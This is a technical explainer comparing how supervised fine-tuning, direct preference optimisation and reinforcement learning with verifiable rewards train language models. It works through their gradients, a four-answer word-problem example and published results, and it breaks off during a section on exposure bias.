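# SFT, DPO and RLVR compared: what each training signal teaches a language model and what it leaves unresolved

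## What are SFT, DPO and RLVR each given to learn from?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR are three methods of training a language model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. SFT uses example answers, DPO uses pairs of answers with the better one marked, and RLVR uses questions whose answers a program can check. Developers often apply all three to the same model, in that order, as part of post-training.

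SFT, DPO and RLVR differ in their training data as well as their mathematics. Each kind of data gives the algorithm only some of the information about what makes an answer good.

### The probability of a response

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To generate a response, software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step until a token that means "end" comes up. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

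$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is the part of the response before that token. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The model is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, when it is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

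Such products shrink quickly as responses get longer. If a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.95, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 28,500. Researchers therefore mostly work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The chance of a correct answer is much larger than the chance of any one correct response, because many different responses can reach the same answer and their probabilities add up.

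Further training changes the model's parameters, θ. Each training step takes one or more responses, computes which change to each parameter would make them more (or less) probable, and adjusts all the parameters a little in that direction. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when one response becomes more probable, others must become less probable. The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a step on one arithmetic problem slightly shifts its answers to other arithmetic problems and to unrelated questions. Developers rely on this effect to extend a skill to new problems, but it can also damage skills the model already had.

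Pretraining teaches a language model to produce plausible text, which isn't always a good answer. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), illustrates this with the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B was post-trained from the same pretrained model. Both models give the correct name, but Tülu adds only the dates of Bush's two terms and then stops.

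Training text contains things a model should know about but not imitate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that if half of all people believe some misconception, a model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, a coding assistant needs to recognise common programming mistakes to correct them, but its own code should resemble the rare good code in the training data. How often a behaviour appears in the text does not show whether a developer wants it, so the developer has to add a signal that does.

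### One problem, three records

The table shows what each method would receive for a short word problem: "A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?" The answer is 18.

| Method | Record | Where the responses come from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A demonstration: the problem, with the response "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 30 = 18. The answer is 18." | Usually a person or a stronger model, before training |
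| DPO | A preference pair: the problem, with that response marked as preferred and "4 × 12 = 46, and 46 − 30 = 16. The answer is 16." marked as rejected | One or more models, before training; a person or another model picks the better one |
| RLVR | The problem, the reference answer 18, and a program that extracts the final number from a response and compares it with 18 | The model in training, during training |

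The program in the last row is a verifier, which turns each response into a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. A demonstration provides one specific wording, while a preference pair ranks two responses. The rejected response in a pair need not be wrong, because a judge may have just found it less clear. A verifier can accept or reject any possible response, but it gives no reward until the model generates a response to check.

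The three methods take different data in TRL, a widely used software library for post-training. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the library's data guide, the SFT trainer can take a prompt and a completion, while the DPO trainer takes a prompt with a "chosen" and a "rejected" completion. The trainer for GRPO, an algorithm common in RLVR, takes only prompts. The guide also lists conversions between formats. Deleting the rejected completion turns a preference pair into a demonstration, and deleting the remaining completion leaves only a prompt. Neither conversion can be reversed without a source for the missing completions, which in RLVR is the model itself.

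*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) released the data behind a family of open models trained with all three methods, so we know in detail who supplied it. The SFT data used about 939,000 prompts. The team generally kept responses already written by a person or a leading model, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the rest. For about 220,000 of the maths problems, GPT-4o wrote both the question and the solution. The demonstrations in this dataset are therefore often the output of a stronger model rather than the work of a human expert.

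To make a pair for each prompt, Lambert and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool and collected a response from each. GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-rated response became the rejected one.

The team needed only 29,946 prompts for RLVR. About half came from two public collections of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems like the baker's) and MATH (harder problems). Code extracted the model's final answer and checked whether it exactly matched the correct one. The other half were instructions with a constraint on form, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and each type of constraint had its own checking function. Nobody had to write an example response for any of these prompts.

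A checking function of this kind can accept many different right answers. In Lambert's example, the model is asked to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier runs whatever program it produces against a few known inputs and outputs. An explanation of opportunity cost has no such test, because someone has to judge how clear and complete it is.

Standard SFT goes over its data once or twice, whereas Lambert notes that RLVR can return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. The model writes new responses each time it attempts a problem, so RLVR 's repeated passes give it new text to learn from, while an SFT demonstration stays the same.

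### Whose responses are they?

A rollout is a complete response that the model generates during training. Training is on-policy when it uses responses from the current model, and off-policy when they come from another source or an earlier version of the model. SFT on human or GPT-4o answers is off-policy, while RLVR is on-policy or nearly so. To keep its machines busy, the Tülu 3 team generated new rollouts while training on the second most recent batch, so each rollout it trained on came from a slightly outdated model.

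DPO falls in between. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers sample both responses from the model as it stands before DPO begins, and people then choose between them. Many projects instead reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. Lambert observes that researchers on preference training call data "on-policy" if it came from the checkpoint where that training started, while reinforcement learning researchers reserve the term for data from the exact current model. By the stricter definition, even pairs sampled from the starting checkpoint are no longer on-policy after the first update, because they stay fixed while the model changes. In Tülu 3, of the pairs built on prompts from the SFT stage, 19,444 included a response from the team's own SFT model, and 96,911 consisted entirely of other models' responses.

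### The older route through a reward model

DPO and RLVR are both simplifications of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT. RLHF typically has three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations. Second, they collect preferences between pairs of its responses and use them to fit a reward model. This second network reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, and it is fitted to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. Third, the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. During this stage, a penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, a fixed copy of its starting point. The penalty is on KL divergence, a measure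 of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rafailov and colleagues say it is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it was fitted on, and because the language model can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this three-stage approach, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage.

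DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In a comparison during the development of Tülu 3, PPO against a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. RLVR keeps the loop of sampling, scoring and updating, but replaces the reward model with a verifier, so that stage uses no preferences. The Tülu 3 version also keeps the KL penalty.

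### Where the names come from

SFT is the oldest of the three ideas. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates it to behaviour cloning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions and never receives a reward. The paper traces that technique to work by Pomerleau in 1991. SFT is also called instruction tuning when it is used to train language models to follow instructions.

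Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in May 2023, but it had little visible effect for some months. Lambert, who worked on several of the early models, says it broke through that autumn because people discovered that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller training steps). Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 were among the first models to show the benefit.

The name RLVR comes from the 2024 Tülu 3 paper by Lambert and colleagues. They first intended to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but dropped that name because a verifier can check code or a formatting constraint even when there is no single true answer. They describe RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods that trained models on their own successful reasoning or on the results of running code. RLVR became prominent through a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) presented in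 *DeepSeek-R1*. An experimental version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Its rewards covered only correct answers and a required layout, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

### The signal is not the algorithm

RLVR and GRPO are separate, although DeepSeek used them together. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is an algorithm that samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. It works with any numerical reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one GRPO stage in DeepSeek-R1's training used only rule-based rewards, and a later one added scores for helpfulness and safety from models of human preference. Tülu 3 used RLVR with PPO instead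 of GRPO.

The same looseness applies to the other two methods. Between those GRPO stages, the DeepSeek team sampled responses from their own partly trained model, kept the best, added other material and ran SFT on about 800,000 examples. The examples were formatted as demonstrations, but much of the text was selected output from earlier versions of the model.

A preference pair can also record whether a response meets a specific requirement. For nearly 20,000 of the Tülu 3 pairs, GPT-4o rewrote an instruction to relax one of its constraints, and the response to the rewritten instruction became the rejected answer to the original because it broke that constraint. A developer could also build a pair from the baker's problem by sampling two responses, using the verifier to find the one that ends in 18, and marking it as preferred. DPO would then learn from an arithmetic check instead of human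 opinion.

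## How does each signal change the probability of an answer?

Each method turns its data into an objective, a number computed from the model's probabilities, which training raises or lowers. Training adjusts the model's parameters using the objective's gradient, written ∇θ, which gives the rate at which the objective changes as each parameter increases. The gradients of SFT, DPO and RLVR all contain the term ∇θ log πθ(y | x), the direction of parameter change that most steeply raises the log-probability of a response y to a prompt x. The methods differ in which responses they apply this term to and in its sign and weight.

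### SFT raises the demonstration

SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the demonstrated response:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\Big]$$

D is the dataset of demonstrations, y* is the demonstrated response, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. The loss is zero when the model gives y* a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Its gradient is the average of −∇θ log πθ(y* | x). Each training step moves the parameters against this gradient, which makes y* more probable.

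The second form of the loss shows that SFT is a series of next-token predictions. At every position, the model receives the demonstration's earlier tokens and predicts the next one. It computes token probabilities from scores called logits using softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The push on the correct token's logit is one minus its probability, and the push on any other token's logit is minus that token's probability. If the model already gives "18" a probability of 0.99 after "48 − 30 =", the push is only 0.01. If the correct token has a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95, whether the token is a digit or an unusual opening word.

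### DPO turns a reward problem into a comparison

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the problem that RLHF solves by sampling, which is to find the policy π that maximizes average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref.

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

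Here r(x, y) is the reward, and the KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over responses drawn from π. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

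The best policy, π*, is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. It is the best because the objective for each prompt can be written as −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The second term doesn't depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*.

This solution is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the equation for the reward instead:

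$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, that chance is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training, πθ, in the place of π*. What is left of the reward is β log[πθ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], called the implicit reward and written r̂(x, y). DPO chooses the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable under these implicit rewards:

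$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or rollouts because it computes a response's implicit reward using only the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to it. The implicit reward is positive if the response has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less probable.

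The derivation proves that DPO and the older method have the same ideal result if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough comparisons to determine the reward differences. It is less informative about training on a finite set of pairs. The loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement.

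The gradient of the loss shows what one pair does to the model:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front is a weight equal to the probability, according to the current implicit rewards, that the rejected response would be preferred. At the first step the model is still identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, even if the model already gave the preferred response a much higher probability. The weight then falls below 0.5 for pairs that the implicit rewards rank correctly and rises above 0.5 for pairs they rank wrongly.

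How quickly the weight shrinks depends on β. With β = 0.1, the default in the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the weight drops from 0.50 to 0.27 once training has multiplied the odds of the preferred over the rejected response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Small changes per token can produce this factor because probabilities multiply across tokens. If each response has 200 tokens, token probabilities need to rise by an average of about 2.5% in the preferred response and fall by about 2.5% in the rejected one.

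Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which maximises the log-probability of the preferred response and minimises that of the rejected one. It has no term that weakens the update for a pair the model has already learned. A model trained this way on a summarisation task wrote the word "when" over and over.

### RLVR raises the chance of passing

In RLVR the objective is the average reward of the model's own responses:

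$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

D now contains only prompts and whatever the verifier needs to check responses. If the reward is 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails, J is the probability that a response passes. Many implementations also subtract a KL penalty, as in the first DPO equation.

There is no way to differentiate through a step like "run the tests". The policy gradient avoids the problem. For one prompt, J is the sum of πθ(y | x) r(x, y) over all responses, and only πθ depends on the parameters. Because ∇θ πθ equals πθ times ∇θ log πθ, the gradient of that sum is also an average over the model's own responses:

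$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

A developer can estimate this average by sampling rollouts and needs only a numerical reward for each one. But a failed rollout has a reward of zero, so it contributes nothing to the estimate. Implementations therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, and the difference is called the advantage. Failed rollouts then get a negative advantage, so training lowers their probability. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response makes the estimate less noisy without changing the average gradient.

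*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, takes the baseline from a group of G rollouts for the same prompt:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a rollout contains an error in its second line but still ends with the right number, training raises the probability of the error along with the rest of the rollout.

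Since rollouts may come from a slightly outdated model, GRPO also multiplies each token's term by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time. A clipping rule stops the term from contributing to the update once this ratio has risen too far for a positive advantage or fallen too far for a negative one.

For binary rewards the whole update has a compact form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that if k of G rollouts pass, one GRPO step on that prompt, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, is

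$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big)$$

where s̄₊ is the average of ∇θ log πθ over the accepted rollouts and s̄₋ is the average over the rejected ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.50 when 4 of 8 pass, 0.43 when 2 pass, and zero when all rollouts pass or all fail, in which case the prompt contributes nothing.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what GRPO maximises. The variant Dr. GRPO omits this division, so the advantages above become +0.75 and −0.25 and the factor in front becomes the square of the standard deviation. A problem with 2 passes in 8 then gets 75% of the weight of an evenly split one, compared with 87% under GRPO. With large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the average pass rate p, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which changes fastest when p is near 0 or 1. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial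 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved results on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled. "Maximise the expected reward" therefore describes GRPO only approximately, although it is exact for the plain policy gradient.

### Four answers to the baker's problem

A small example makes the three gradients comparable. Suppose a model has only four possible responses to the baker's problem, whose answer is 18:

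- A multiplies 4 by 12 to get 48, subtracts 30 and answers 18.
- B says that 4 × 12 = 46 and that 46 − 30 = 18. Its two errors cancel.
- C confidently answers 16.
- D says "I am not sure".

Each response has its own adjustable score, and softmax turns the four scores into probabilities. The developer uses A as the demonstration for SFT, prefers A to C for DPO, and, for RLVR, uses a verifier that accepts any response ending in 18. The table shows how each training signal changes each score.

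| Response | Probability | SFT on A | DPO, A over C, first step | RLVR, accepting A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 0.10 | +0.90 | +0.5β | +0.07 |
| B: correct answer, faulty working | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.14 |
| C: confidently wrong | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.5β | −0.18 |
| D: "I am not sure" | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.03 |

Only the signs and the relative sizes within a column are meaningful. The absolute sizes depend on β and the learning rate, which developers set separately for each method.

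The SFT column follows the same rule as for tokens. The value is one minus the probability for the demonstration and minus the probability for every other response. SFT pushes B down, although its answer is correct, because B is not the demonstration. It pushes C down three times as hard because C is three times as probable. The calculation does not take into account which of them is correct.

For DPO, raising A's log-probability would lower B's score by 0.20, and lowering C's would raise it by 0.20. The two effects cancel, and the same happens for D, so a preference for A over C has no direct effect on the score of any third response. A developer who wanted to discourage faulty working could write another pair with A preferred to B, even though the verifier in this example cannot distinguish between them.

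In the RLVR column, each push is the response's probability times (its reward minus the average reward of 0.30). For A that is 0.10 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.07, and for B it is 0.20 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.14. RLVR pushes B's faulty working up twice as hard as A's clear solution because the model already produces B twice as often. D's honest "I am not sure" gets the same reward as C's wrong answer, and its downward push is smaller only because the model produces it less often.

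A response's probability can rise even when its score falls, because the four probabilities must add up to one. After an SFT step that changes the scores by a tenth of the amounts in the table, B's probability rises slightly, from 20.0% to 20.2%, because C's score falls much more than B's. If training continues on this one demonstration, A's probability approaches 100% and B's approaches zero. Under DPO, B and D also gain some of the probability that C loses. They gain in proportion to their existing probabilities, so B stays twice as likely as D.

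RLVR has no unique end point here, because the expected reward reaches its maximum of 1 whenever A and B together have all the probability, however it is split between them. Adding a KL penalty preserves the starting ratio. The closed-form solution in the DPO derivation shows that the best policy multiplies the starting probabilities of A and B by the same factor because they have the same reward, so B remains twice as likely as A.

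The RLVR column also averages over everything the model could write, but a real training step uses only the rollouts in its group. A group of 8 has a 43% chance of containing no A's. If the group contains two B's, five C's and one D, GRPO raises B's score, lowers the scores of C and D, and leaves A's unchanged.

In a real model, the responses share parameters instead of having separate scores, so an update that changes the probability of A also changes the probability of B, which resembles A more than D does. The table shows only the direct effect of each signal, without these indirect changes.

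### How much information a record carries

SFT provides a target at every token, DPO provides one comparison per pair, and RLVR with a binary reward provides one pass-or-fail result per rollout, regardless of the rollout's length. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of how small an update post-training needs, estimates this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes. It argues that the information from supervised learning grows with the number of tokens, while a policy gradient gets a roughly fixed amount per rollout. At one bit per rollout, a run on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 rollouts each provides about 320,000 bits. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training rollouts provided 5.3 million bits.

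One bit is the ceiling. If rollouts pass with probability p, the verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At the 30% pass rate of the baker's example that is 0.88 bits. At 1% it is 0.08, since a failure is what anyone would have predicted, and a group of 8 rollouts then yields about 0.65 bits altogether. The label on a preference pair is also limited to one bit. The text of the pair can add more if it comes from another model, because it may contain things the model in training would not have written.

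RLVR looks even worse per unit of compute. The essay *bits per sample* multiplies samples per arithmetic operation by the bits in each sample, and finds that reinforcement learning scores lower on both for most of training. A model may have to generate tens of thousands of tokens to get a single reward.

SFT on a model's own successful rollouts does worse in practice than reinforcement learning, even though it has a target at every token of the same text, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). The essay's explanation, which is openly speculative, is that most of the bits in SFT concern wording that has no bearing on success, and they drown out the few that do, whereas the verifier's single bit is entirely about the task. The essay accepts that reinforcement learning has little information and concludes that it suits tasks where the model needs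 only a small change.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* by restricting how much a model could store. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained a tiny add-on to it on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. The model scored 76% before this training. With 13 trainable parameters, GRPO raised the score to 91% and SFT raised it to 83%. With 120, GRPO reached 95% and SFT 84%. SFT worked best with at least a million trainable parameters.

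Morris and colleagues explain the result by arguing that resampling separates signal from noise. Across many rollouts, the features that matter for correctness correlate with the reward, and the rest average out. A demonstration doesn't mark which of its features matter, so a model trained with SFT has to store the incidental wording as well as the method. The result is strong evidence that RLVR needs less storage on this kind of problem, though not that it teaches more. Morris and colleagues note that their SFT data was off-policy, and that pretraining may have included similar problems, particularly for Qwen models.

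A denser signal can still help when it measures the right thing. On-policy distillation uses a teacher model's probabilities to grade every token of the model's own rollouts. *SRPO* (2026) reports that such methods match reinforcement learning with sparse rewards in 10 to 100 times fewer gradient steps. Counting bits is therefore useful for comparing signals about the same text and goal, but it cannot by itself rank SFT, DPO and RLVR.

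### SFT rewritten as reinforcement learning

The three gradients look similar enough that several papers treat them as cases of a single method. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

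The symbol **1**[y = y*] is 1 if the sampled response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The SFT gradient is a policy gradient with this exact-match test as its verifier, except that it divides each reward by the probability of the response.

The baker's example confirms this. If the verifier accepted only A, the RLVR pushes would be +0.09, −0.02, −0.06 and −0.01, which are the SFT pushes multiplied by 0.10, the probability of A. The 200-token response in the previous section has a probability of 1 in 28,500, so the SFT pushes would be 28,500 times as large as the RLVR pushes. In practice, RLVR would also need about 28,500 rollouts, on average, to sample that response once, whereas in SFT somebody supplies it as a demonstration.

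Wu and colleagues describe the rewriting as "solely" a theoretical lens, but they use it to explain and fix a practical problem. They blame the division by πθ for SFT's weaker performance on new problems, because it produces large updates wherever the model gave the demonstration a low probability. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by that token's probability. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 maths demonstrations, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and 31.6% with dynamic fine-tuning. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 1.2% to only 3.2% with SFT and 4.7% with dynamic fine-tuning. The formula suggests one reason for caution, since a token with a probability of 0.001 now has almost no effect, and such tokens are where a demonstration can teach the model the most.

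The two gradients agree at each step, but the two methods don't optimize the same fixed objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward for a response is fixed, while the reward in the rewritten SFT gradient contains πθ and so changes with every update. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that SFT and RL together "ultimately" collapse to the RL objective therefore goes a little further than the algebra supports.

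### One formula for several methods

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, built a general formula from four interchangeable parts:

$$\text{gradient} = \mathbf{1}_{\text{stable}}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{den}}}\;\cdot\;\hat A\;\cdot\;\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$$

The first part is a mask that switches off risky updates, such as PPO's clipping. The denominator π_den is a probability that rescales each token's update. Lv and colleagues write it π_ref, but it is not DPO's reference model. Â is the advantage, and the last part is the gradient of the model's probability, πθ. SFT has no mask, an advantage of 1 and πθ as its denominator, which gives ∇θπθ/πθ, or ∇θ log πθ. GRPO uses the clipping mask, the group advantage and the probability under the model that produced the rollouts. The paper's main table covers SFT, PPO, GRPO and five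 other reinforcement learning methods. It omits DPO, in which the weight on each response depends on the probability of the other response in the pair.

Lv and colleagues derive the formula from a common objective:

$$J_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{demo}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where π_demo is the distribution that the demonstrations came from and μ sets how much it matters to stay close to them. The gradient is the policy gradient plus μ times the SFT update. They conclude that the two can train a model jointly "without intrinsic conflict", and use this to motivate Hybrid Post-Training, which switches between the SFT and RL losses.

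The result proves that adding the two losses is coherent, but not that both make the same answers more probable. In the baker's example, RLVR raises B's score by 0.14 and SFT lowers it by 0.20, so the two cancel at μ = 0.7. Below that value the combined update raises B's score, and above it the update lowers it. The formula doesn't set μ, so the developer has to decide how far to trust a correct answer that differs from the demonstration. Lv and colleagues also note that their estimators should all improve the common objective only given enough samples and certain assumptions about how the data is distributed, and they acknowledge that real datasets are too limited to cover the possible responses.

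Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) connect SFT to DPO in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*. They start with the goal of matching an expert's behaviour, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. They then rewrite this as a joint search for a reward function and the best policy for it. For any given reward, the best policy has the same closed form as in the DPO derivation, so they can replace the reward with an implicit reward. This leaves the SFT loss plus terms that don't affect the gradient. They conclude that SFT learns an implicit reward, just as DPO does.

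That conclusion depends on two choices by Wang and colleagues. They measure the mismatch with the expert by total variation, and other distances lead to other losses. They also assume an initial reward for which the untrained policy is already optimal. The reference model appears only as a constant in the SFT version, so nothing in the loss keeps SFT close to its starting point. They compensated with a lower learning rate during SFT. In the largest gain, the model's win rate on instruction-following after DPO rose from 15.6% to 21.5%.

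However, any policy has an implicit reward, even one damaged at random, because it is the best policy for the reward β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. After long SFT on A, the baker's model would have a very low implicit reward for B, although nobody had ever judged B. The same calculation works on both models because they share this form, but whether the result reflects anyone's judgement depends on the data.

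*DeepSeekMath* had already proposed a unified gradient that includes DPO. The gradient multiplies ∇θ log πθ for each token by a coefficient, which is 1 for SFT, plus or minus the pair's weight for DPO, and the advantage plus a KL term for GRPO. The paper also treats the source of the responses as a separate component and tests its effect by comparing two methods. Both sampled solutions to maths problems, discarded the wrong ones and ran SFT on the rest, so both used a coefficient of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The first method drew all its solutions from the initial model, while the second drew them from the current model throughout training. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the two performed about equally early in training. Later, as the current model's solutions diverged from the initial model's, the second method scored clearly higher on both benchmarks.

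DPO and GRPO can update the model in the same direction for one step. If a GRPO group has two rollouts, one that passes and one that fails, Bay and Yearick's formula gives an update of 0.5 times the difference between their gradients. The first DPO step on the same two responses is 0.5β times that difference. After that, DPO reuses the stored pair, with a weight that shrinks as the passing response becomes more probable relative to the failing one, while GRPO samples two new responses from the updated model and runs the verifier on them.

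## What does learning from demonstrations leave out about the model's own mistakes?

During SFT, a model predicts each token of a demonstration from the correct tokens before it. If a model trained on the baker's problem later writes "4 × 12 = 46", it has to continue from a line that no demonstration contained. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the basic limits of SFT.

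A demonstration also doesn't mark any particular answer as wrong. In the four-answer example, SFT on A lowered the probability of B too, even though B's final answer was correct.

### How one error becomes many

The simplest calculation assumes that every token has a 0.1% chance of being an error from which the model can't recover. The chance of failing somewhere in 1,000 tokens is then

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

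or 63%. For 100 tokens it is 9.5%, and for 10,000 tokens failure is almost certain.

Research on imitation learning, mostly in robotics and games, reached a more general result before language models existed. Jiang and colleagues trace the worry about compounding errors to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell. Its bound concerns a learner that takes T actions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the learner acts differently from the expert in situations that the expert reaches. If J is the expected total cost, then

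$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The probability that the learner departs from the expert's path at some point is at most Tε, and a departure adds at most T to the total loss, so the expected extra loss is at most T²ε. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected extra loss would be at most Tε.

The bound applies only if ε holds for new problems from the same source, which low error on the training set doesn't guarantee. Because ε contains no information about situations the expert never reaches, the bound is calculated from the worst case for everything after the first departure. It therefore gives an upper limit but doesn't predict the actual result. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 1,000, which is the maximum possible anyway. A language model also departs from a demonstration whenever it chooses another wording, and most of those departures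 are harmless.

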